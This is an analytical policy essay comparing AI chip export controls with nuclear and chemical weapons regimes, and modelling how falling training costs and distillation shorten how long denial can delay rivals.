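The bomb that India tested in May 1974 contained plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India hadn't joined the treaty, so the test didn't violate it. In response, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975 to coordinate their nuclear exports. They published common guidelines in 1978, including a list of goods that they would sell only under international safeguards.

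The Soviet Union was included from the start because a supplier group does little if a major supplier is missing. If six countries refuse to sell a reprocessing plant and the seventh offers one, the buyer still gets the plant and the six only lose the business. The group also needed France, a leading nuclear exporter that had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it gave the French government a way to accept common export rules without joining the treaty.

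The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to take part. It sold reactors to Eastern Europe and generally took back the used fuel, from which a buyer could have extracted plutonium. It didn't want its allies to have nuclear weapons, and it was even more opposed to West Germany having them. Stricter rules for everyone meant West German and American companies couldn't win customers by placing fewer conditions on buyers.

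All six of the other founding members also belonged to CoCom. So in the late 1970s the same governments met in Paris to decide what technology to keep from the Soviet Union, and met with the Soviet Union in London to decide what to keep from third countries. They could deny technology to Moscow while running a supplier group with it because the two efforts had different purposes. The London group was not meant to weaken Soviet power, and the Soviet Union, already a nuclear state, had nothing to lose from rules about newcomers.

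A group like this limits what its members sell but not their own weapons. A powerful member can also win exceptions to the group's rules. In 2008, after the United States pressed hard for it, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear sites under safeguards.

In one respect, such a group would be easier to make work for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But having fewer manufacturers also makes it easier for one country and its allies to run the group without their rival, as CoCom's members did.

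### An equal ban: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member agrees never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. The convention has no list of recognised holders. Even the exception for research on protection, such as testing gas masks, is the same for every member, and none may hold more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes.

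The United States nearly secured a tiered version of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the country destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons over eight years if the Soviet Union joined the treaty, but keep the last 2 per cent until every state capable of making such weapons had joined too. The proposal followed the same order of steps as Baruch's, on a smaller scale. In May 1991 Bush gave up the demand to keep the last 2 per cent, along with the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and negotiators finished the text the following year.

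Eight states eventually declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and had to destroy them while inspectors watched. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. The delay was embarrassing, but the United States did give up an entire class of weapon even though it was the leading power.

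Routine inspections cover the sites that members declare. For suspected secret sites, any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 states on the organisation's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The United States and Russia have one vote each, like any other council member. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishment, but Moscow wouldn't accept that. The convention's negotiators removed the veto from inspections only, so a serious violation still goes to the Security Council, where Russia and the United States can block a response.

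The convention has been weaker in practice than on paper. No member requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, partly because a government that accused another and found nothing would look foolish. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. Syria joined in 2013 and had its declared stockpile destroyed, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine.

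Members must also restrict trade with states outside the convention. The convention bars members from selling these states the most dangerous chemicals, and since 2000 it has also banned trade with them in a second group, which includes some ingredients for industrial products. For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, the buyer's government has to certify that the chemicals won't become weapons. Companies in those states therefore have a commercial reason to want their governments to join.

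Customs officers enforce these limits as export controls, but any state can end the limits it faces by accepting the same ban as everyone else. The American chip controls of 2022 did not offer China that option.

The strongest states gave up relatively little by accepting an equal ban on chemical weapons, since a country with nuclear weapons and a modern air force has little need for nerve gas. But the nuclear powers consider their arsenals essential to their security and have never accepted an equal ban on nuclear weapons. Governments that regard advanced AI as the basis of future military and economic power might treat it more like nuclear weapons.

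### Collusion between the superpowers

During the Cold War, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both depended on cooperation between Washington and Moscow. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains how this cooperation worked, using a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of players whose best choices depend on one another's.

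The treaty was usually explained either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everybody else, or as a grand bargain, in which states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it in exchange for civilian technology and the promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman argue that the cartel and the bargain depend on each other. Forcing a determined government to give up a weapons programme takes so much effort that the superpowers can do it only if most states comply willingly. Most states are willing to comply only if they expect somebody to stop the few that aren't.

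Suppose, for illustration, that 40 states could build a bomb and that the superpowers together are willing to stop at most six by force or pressure. If all 40 want the bomb, enforcement is hopeless. If 35 would rather live in a world with few nuclear states, the superpowers need to stop only the other five, which is within their limit. But if they let those five go ahead, some of the 35 will have nuclear-armed neighbours and may change their minds, soon leaving more than six states to stop.

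Both superpowers have to take part, partly to share the burden and partly because each could exploit the other's restraint. If Washington threatened to abandon an ally over its weapons programme, Moscow could offer that ally protection. Moscow could also arm its own allies while Washington restrained its own. Each could accept the sacrifices of restraining its allies only if the other did the same.

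In the 1950s neither superpower was ready to do so, because each saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. By Coe and Vaynman's account, they changed their minds after France and China became more troublesome allies as they acquired nuclear weapons, and the superpowers concluded that proliferation was weakening their own alliances. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory against documents on how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and against data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. They found support for the model's predictions. The theory implies that the regime substantially reduced the spread of the bomb, contrary to the findings of earlier studies.

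They chose the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of particular states.

Maddux and Macdonald (2017) discussed the article with three other scholars in *Article Review Forum 68*. One of them, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, accepted that the superpowers colluded but doubted the article's explanation. He thought they did so mainly because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States, which gave both a reason to make the Cold War less dangerous. Moscow's chief worry was always West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said plainly that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

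Nuti's other objection, that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was happening, is a stronger challenge to the idea of a general rule. The Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India could help to balance China. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and set aside its objections to the Pakistani bomb. The model can allow for a few exceptions, but the superpowers chose these for their own reasons, without a vote by the other members.

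### What "universal" has to mean

If this account is roughly right, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is both universal and a superpower arrangement. Nearly every state has joined it, and every member has some duty under it. Each superpower gave up the option of strengthening an alliance by sharing nuclear weapons with it, and the United States dropped its plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet. Yet both kept building nuclear weapons for themselves, which the states they policed could not do.

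A better test of whether a regime binds the leader is whether it limits the leader's own freedom to build, keep or use the dangerous technology. Counting members, or checking that everyone has duties, isn't enough. Limits on selling the technology shouldn't count, because then every denial control would pass, including the American chip controls, which limit what Nvidia can sell.

The Chemical Weapons Convention passes the test of binding the leader too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty barely passes, because its disarmament article has no deadline, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group fails. The Baruch Plan would have passed only after its last stage, so the test has to include when the limit takes effect. Belfield and others have proposed AI agreements modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For these, the test is whether American companies would have to stop at the same capability limit as Chinese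 ones, and on the same day.

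## Controls that fit neither type cleanly

Since 2025, American officials and strategists have devised controls that apply far beyond China, and at least one that allows sales to China. None binds the leader, because none would make an American company stop at a capability limit. But they differ in whom they bind, who agreed to them and what the United States gave up, and some serve nonproliferation as well as denial.

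### The AI Diffusion Framework

Before January 2025, chip controls applied to China and a limited group of other countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, also called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

Tier 1 was 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy as many chips as they liked. Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy almost none. Tier 2 was everyone else, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, as well as Poland and the Baltic states, despite their being NATO members.

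According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, each Tier 2 country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, up to the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards this cap. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The 19 requirements included vetting staff and protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Cloud companies also had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. These limits might keep out spies, but they also take business from Chinese manufacturers.

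No other country had a vote on these controls. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered to double the cap of any government that aligned its export controls with those of the United States, which was the closest thing to consent.

The Framework restricted where American companies could put their AI computing power but let them train models as powerful as they liked. They had to keep at least half of that computing power in the United States and three-quarters in Tier 1 countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. These limits were a light burden because, according to CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters in Tier 1. The White House counted "keeping frontier training at home" among the benefits.

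The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave both nonproliferation and competitive reasons for its controls. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to maintain its technological leadership.

CSIS says the aim was to keep Tier 2 at least a generation behind the frontier, which it puts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The cap alone would not have done that. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 50,000 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two months, if a country devoted them all to one cluster and one training run. The cap would have mattered more over time because it was a fixed amount of computing power, equal to only about 13,000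 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. A country at its limit would have fallen further behind each time American companies built a bigger cluster.

The Framework's treatment of model weights is harder to explain as nonproliferation. Companies needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries, yet anyone could still publish the weights of an open model for the whole world, terrorists included, to download. (American export law generally leaves published information alone, so this may have had more to do with the law than with strategy.)

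Nobody ever had to comply, because the Trump administration dropped enforcement just before most of the requirements were due to start. The text stayed in the regulations, as McGuire pointed out in 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes a long period of uncertainty about which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule has since formally repealed the tiers, the caps and the control on model weights, but it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

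### Binding third countries to deny China

The November rule dealt with a gap in the earlier controls. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them legally elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

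Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia and plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the seller needs a licence because Malaysia is one of five countries (with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) from which the Bureau considers chips especially likely to be diverted to China. The seller also needs a licence because of the Chinese tenant, and would need it even if the data centre were in Finland. If an American company built the same data centre in Malaysia, the seller would no longer need the Malaysian licence as long as it filed monthly reports, but it would still need the licence for the Chinese tenant.

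The tenant rule applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the scale at which CSIS places GPT-4, a model released in 2023. So the limit allows small projects but not the training of a leading model. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, because the Bureau doesn't consider them a comparable threat.

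The five governments didn't agree to the rule, but it gives them reasons to help enforce it. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that the Bureau will weigh each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement when deciding on licences. The Bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Data centre owners may feel even more aggrieved, because the Bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale, but now maintains that some of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023.

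Nvidia, which lobbied against the rule, may lose sales. The United States otherwise gives up nothing, and American cloud companies gain an advantage over local competitors in all five countries.

The Bureau openly says the rule is meant to "undermine" the ability of companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It also mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but the rule mostly sorts companies by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so a reckless developer in France could still rent as many chips as it could afford.

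### Selling China the H200

President Trump let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. In January 2026 his administration arranged to collect the payment as a tariff when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to China, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

The Bureau's January rule set conditions besides the cap on volume. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the seller has to certify that its Chinese orders won't leave American customers short. The buyer must have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. None of the conditions limits how capable a model the buyer may train.

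The main strategic defence of the policy is that it keeps China dependent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made this argument in July 2025 about the weaker H20, saying the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia chips, switching to Huawei chips means redoing much of that work. Their money also goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei, and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply.

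This arrangement is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. It is a weaker form of denial because it trades part of the lead for money and influence, but it still aims to stay ahead of China. China's government is not a party to it and promises nothing about AI safety in return.

A weakness of the argument from dependence is that a threat to cut off chips works only while the customer has no other supplier, and a customer that expects to be cut off has a strong reason to find one. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese companies buy the chips and how quickly Huawei can supply substitutes.

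The policy remained in place after the tightening in November. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Bureau still reviews sales of certain lower-performance chips to China case by case and presumes denial for anything better. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reported that Washington had allowed limited H200 shipments under licence, though this doesn't establish how many chips arrived. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

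### Keeping AI from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its nonproliferation part is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and sets no limit on what the United States or China may build. For the rivalry between those two countries, the paper separately proposes a form of deterrence in which each could sabotage the other's bid for dominance.

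*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, using export licences, checks on resale and features in the chips that confirm their location. Developers would guard model weights against theft, since a thief who copies the weights doesn't need the chips that trained them. They would also build safeguards into the models and check who their customers are, so that somebody couldn't simply ask a model for help making a pathogen.

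The United States and China would each have a selfish reason to do this, because either could be the victim of an engineered pandemic. The same kind of shared interest brought Washington and Moscow together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The controls would have the consent of the two powers but not of those they refused to supply. The leader would have to restrict its sales and protect its models, but it could still build whatever it liked, which a universal regime would not allow.

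The same tools would also work for denial. A chip that reports its location can expose a terrorist's front company or a Chinese AI lab, and The Tech Portal mentions reports that the US government has already hidden trackers in some shipments to catch diversion. The proposal suits both powers only if China counts as a legitimate holder of advanced chips, but American export law currently puts China in the same country group as North Korea.

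### Telling denial from nonproliferation

Washington restricts AI chip exports to all 22 countries in that group, but the rule serves two purposes. The obvious concern with North Korea is what a reckless government might do with advanced AI, while the restrictions on China are largely meant to preserve a US lead. A Bureau official could refuse an export application for either country under the same paragraph of the regulations.

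Covering many countries doesn't make a control universal either. The Diffusion Framework covered more countries than the Chemical Weapons Convention has members, but it did not bind the United States, which wrote it. Adding countries to a denial control can simply close off more of the rival's routes to chips, as the November rule does.

An outsider could learn more by asking whether a rival that met the safety conditions would be supplied. A Chinese company that satisfied all 19 of the Framework's security requirements, admitted American inspectors and trained nothing above an agreed limit would still have had no way to apply for trusted status, because the Framework offered none to companies in Tier 3. Under the current rules, its application for a Blackwell chip would still face a presumption of denial. The United Arab Emirates, which was in Tier 2 and spent months negotiating with Washington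 over access, now gets a presumption of approval. Under the H200 policy, the Chinese company would get chips, but so would one that had accepted no limit on its training.

A refusal to sell doesn't prove that the purpose is denial. American officials might want to supply a safe Chinese company but doubt that it could turn down a request from China's army, or that inspectors would notice if it broke its promise. In that case they should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. The purpose is safety if they would sell once inspectors could check the limits, and denial if they would refuse however good the evidence was. The officials may not all agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government over whether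 to issue it.

What a control leaves out can also suggest its purpose. A government worried mainly about terrorists would care a great deal about model weights, which anyone can copy once they leak. The November rule removed the Framework's control on weights while tightening access to chips. This suggests the aim was denial to rivals, although the weights control had never operated and covered only closed models.

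Finally, an outsider could check whether the limit changes as the leader advances. If the goal is denial, the United States can let China have better chips each year as long as its own improve too. A limit meant to stop people from making a pathogen has to stay at the capability where that becomes possible, whatever American companies build next. A chip limit for this purpose may even have to get stricter, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. The H200 decision instead loosened the limit on chips.

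## How falling training costs limit what denial can do

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given capability needs, so when it doubles, the compute needed halves. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Cheaper chips explain part of that fall, and better methods explain the rest.

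If dangerous capabilities also become cheaper to train, a shortage of chips won't keep anyone from getting them forever. How much this matters for export controls depends on which of two gaps the controls are meant to maintain.

### The frontier and the threshold

Denial may keep a rival behind the frontier, but it can only delay the rival from reaching a dangerous threshold. The frontier advances with each system the leader builds, so a rival can improve every year and still be just as far behind. A dangerous threshold is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the cost of reaching it falls no matter who is in the lead.

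Pilz and colleagues describe two simultaneous effects of rising efficiency. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford any given capability. The "performance effect" is that each developer can do more with the money it already spends. They imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a system with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to something much more powerful, so it keeps its lead even though all three now have X.

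People who say that chip controls are working and people who say that they are failing can both be right, because the first group usually points to the lead and the second often points to the spread of X.

### How long the rival has to wait

Suppose that when the leader first reaches a dangerous threshold, training such a model takes *C* times as much compute as the rival has. Better methods then divide the compute needed by *e* each year, while the rival's own compute multiplies by *k*. (Here *e* stands for efficiency. It isn't the mathematical constant.) After *T* years, the two changes have together closed the gap by a factor of (*e* × *k*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The rival arrives when this equals *C*, and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

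*T* = ln *C* / ln(*e* × *k*)

Suppose the rival has a hundredth of the compute it needs (*C* = 100) and doubles its compute every year (*k* = 2). The table also shows the case where the leader makes its controls ten times tighter, so that the rival starts with a thousandth of what it needs.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*e*) | Wait with a hundredth of the compute | Wait with a thousandth | Time gained by tightening |
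|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 16-fold | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |

Tightening the controls tenfold would take an enormous diplomatic and policing effort. It would delay a rival by another 1.3 years if efficiency improves slowly and about half a year if it improves fast, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the gap between what training requires and what the rival has.

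Assuming a hundredfold gap may also overstate what denial can do. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is a 14-fold gap. If reaching the threshold required all of Colossus 2 and the rival had only Horinger, the rival would wait about a year and a half at *e* = 3 and less than seven months at *e* = 60. Using two data centres to compare two countries is crude, and a developer can train in several places at once.

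The leader can also try to slow the rival's compute growth. If it stopped that growth (*k* = 1), the wait in the hundredfold example would rise from 2.6 to 4.2 years at *e* = 3, but only by about two months at *e* = 60. To keep the rival out permanently, the leader would have to shrink the rival's compute as fast as efficiency improves. The rival would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year at *e* = 3, and 98 per cent at *e* = 60. Export controls can stop deliveries and make repairs harder, but they don't take away the chips a country already has.

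The formula assumes that the rival benefits from every improvement in method. This used to be nearly true. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think methods now spread mainly through leaks, researchers changing employers, and several teams having the same idea. A leader that keeps its secrets well can lower its rival's *e*, which chip controls don't do.

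### How fast does the cost fall?

For some time, the usual estimate was that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell threefold a year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. The study covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and left out post-training, in which developers refine the model.

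The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Tests of AI tend to become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. To make such comparisons possible, the paper combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. If enough models have taken the same two tests, their scores show how much harder one test is than the other, and a chain of such comparisons can connect models that never took the same test.

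They then separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Meta had trained each family of Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so the differences within a family showed the effect of compute alone. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points of capability. Frontier models were improving by about 0.3 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. Getting those 0.3 points from compute alone would have taken about six times as much compute, so *e* = 6.

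The estimate is weak because it rests on only three model families, and their results differ. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly improvement, while the Llama 3.1 models imply a 20-fold one. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1- to 50-fold, so their data are consistent with no improvement at all.

The figures of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. The paper uses a simpler method. For each capability level, it finds the first model to reach that level and each later model that did so with less compute than any before, then fits a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. The median fall across capability levels was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60-fold.

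These lines rest on very few models, and some of the slopes are absurd. At one capability level, the compute needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year, because Grok 3 reached that level first with a huge amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the data overstate how much less compute newer models need, because developers increasingly tune them for the tests and because "reasoning" models replace some training with extra computation each time they are used. Rerunning the analysis without two suspect models lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16. The post's own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Even the critic forecast that the compute needed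 to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, but thought this overstated the underlying progress.

The two December 2025 estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better methods push the frontier forward, so they excluded models that had learned from other models. MIRI estimated how quickly followers catch up, by any means, to a level someone else has already reached. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for denial, even though estimates of it are rougher.

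*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports the distinction with an analysis of 809 models. They found that 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier was due to compute, which the top developers had increased almost 5,000-fold. But the compute required to reach a fixed, low score, one that a model had first reached by January 2023, fell 50-fold among the major developers and about 8,000-fold when the analysis included small ones. Over the 26 months to March 2025, when the data end, those falls come to roughly sixfold and 60-fold a year.

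In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho found estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and reported a criticism that one of his papers might overstate the growth rate by up to nine times. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, the rival in the hundredfold example waits about a year and a half. Insiders' estimates aren't necessarily higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as guessing about fourfold in 2025.

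The actual lag offers a rough check on *e*. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese developers had a fourteenth of the compute they needed and doubled it each year, *e* would have to be nearly 50 for the formula to give a seven-month lag. If they had a fifth, *e* = 8 would be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the gap in training compute, so this doesn't settle the value of *e*, but threefold looks too slow for a follower.

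### Would a dangerous capability get cheaper at the same rate?

All these estimates come from exam-like tests, often at low scores. A dangerous capability could behave differently if it depends on scarce data about pathogens, for example, or on skills that the tests don't capture.

Evidence also suggests that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was about sixfold in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP but 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, a rival with little compute would have a lower *e* than the leader, and denial would delay it for longer than the table suggests. However, the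 experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and frontier models use a hundred million times more.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were already doing large runs. A developer with a long-term shortage of compute might look for methods that favour small ones, as academic labs already do to some extent. In that case, denial would push the rival towards research that makes denial less effective. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be.

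### Learning from the leader's model

Ho was puzzled by how much improvement better algorithms would have to explain if the estimates were right. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs aren't that different. He thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data. Other AI models are an important source of such data.

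In the distillation that McGuire described, the follower trains its own model (the "student") on the written answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"), which can include worked solutions to difficult problems. The student can learn more if the follower can also see the probabilities behind those answers. Ordinary text shows a model only which word came next. For the sentence "The doctor examined the ...", the teacher might give "patient" a probability of 70 per cent, "wound" 10 per cent and "X-ray" 5 per cent, so the student learns from every plausible answer at once. Either way, the follower doesn't have to rediscover what the teacher's developer spent heavily to find out.

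An early example was DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A saving of that size, about 33-fold, would cut the wait in the hundredfold example from 2.6 years to about seven months at *e* = 3. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because BERT was tiny by today's standards and a student may copy a teacher's test scores more easily than its deeper abilities.

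With distillation, a rival's progress depends on the leader's. The leader pays to train a model that reaches the threshold, and when it sells access, a rival can use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. Chip controls do not prevent this. The leader can make copying harder by limiting how many questions each customer asks, watching for suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. The surest defence is not to release the model, but then the leader loses the income that pays for the next one.

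A follower doesn't need to train at all if a developer publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. Anyone who can download the model has the capability immediately, so the formula no longer applies. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the leader, so this can happen soon after a breakthrough. For a terrorist group that could never afford its own training run, a developer's decision to publish will probably matter more than *C* or *e*.

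### Time to prepare defences

Denial can still be useful. Pilz and colleagues argue that because the best-funded developers reach each capability first, society has time to prepare before others get it. Testers can find out what the new model can do and warn governments. The developers can use it to fix software flaws before someone finds them with a weaker model. Governments can require companies that make custom DNA to check each order, so that instructions for a pathogen aren't enough to produce one.

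On this view, defenders must prepare within the waiting time *T*. A year might be long enough to repair the most important software, if its users install the updates, but it is very little time to develop a vaccine and manufacture it for a whole population. If *e* is 3, defenders in the hundredfold example have more than two and a half years. Whether denial is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the value of *e*.

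Pilz and colleagues discuss several limits to this argument. Some capabilities favour the attacker so strongly that even a better model doesn't help the defender. A system that predicts protein behaviour very well may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a worse system designed. Developers can also miss a dangerous capability at first, so part of the interval passes before anyone starts preparing. And if nobody can control the model, the leader can't safely use it for defence.

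The leader would have an interval even without export controls because it spends more. A chip control adds only the extra wait it causes, and only for the actors it affects. Restricting chips to China gives defenders more time before China reaches a threshold, but it does much less to delay a small group elsewhere. Such a group might start with a hundred-thousandth of the compute it needs. Even if it could double its compute every year, it would have to wait more than six years at *e* = 3, or about two and a half at *e* = 60, regardless of China's chip supply.

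### One copy or a million

AI developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. So a rival that has trained such a model can easily run one copy, but a shortage of chips would still limit its ability to run a million.

Whether this helps depends on how many copies of a model the harm requires. If a group wants a recipe for a pathogen, one copy may be enough. MIRI's post cites research in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which almost any attacker could afford. But a government that wants to run its army's logistics on AI, attack thousands of networks at once or automate its scientific research needs a very large number of copies, and a country with a hundredth of the leader's chips can run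 only roughly a hundredth as many copies of the same model. For these uses, denial still limits the rival after *T*, and the leader can use its larger fleet for defence.

This advantage also erodes if the rival needs only a fixed amount of work from its models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold a year, after excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The rival can therefore run more copies each year on the same chips. The leader can too, so it will still run more copies than the rival as long as it has more chips.

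### Is the rival falling further behind?

McGuire expects the chip controls to hold China back more as training requires more chips, because staying close to the frontier then costs more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly predicts that China's shortage will become more acute as its developers need more compute. Mertens and colleagues also support this argument, finding that compute drives the frontier and concluding that developers without access to more and more of it are likely to fall behind there.

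Under the waiting-time formula, McGuire could be right about the frontier and denial could still be temporary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the rival's compute only doubles each year, the ratio of the compute the newest model needs to the compute the rival has grows 2.5-fold a year. Each year, that adds about six months to the lag at *e* = 3 and just over two months at *e* = 60.

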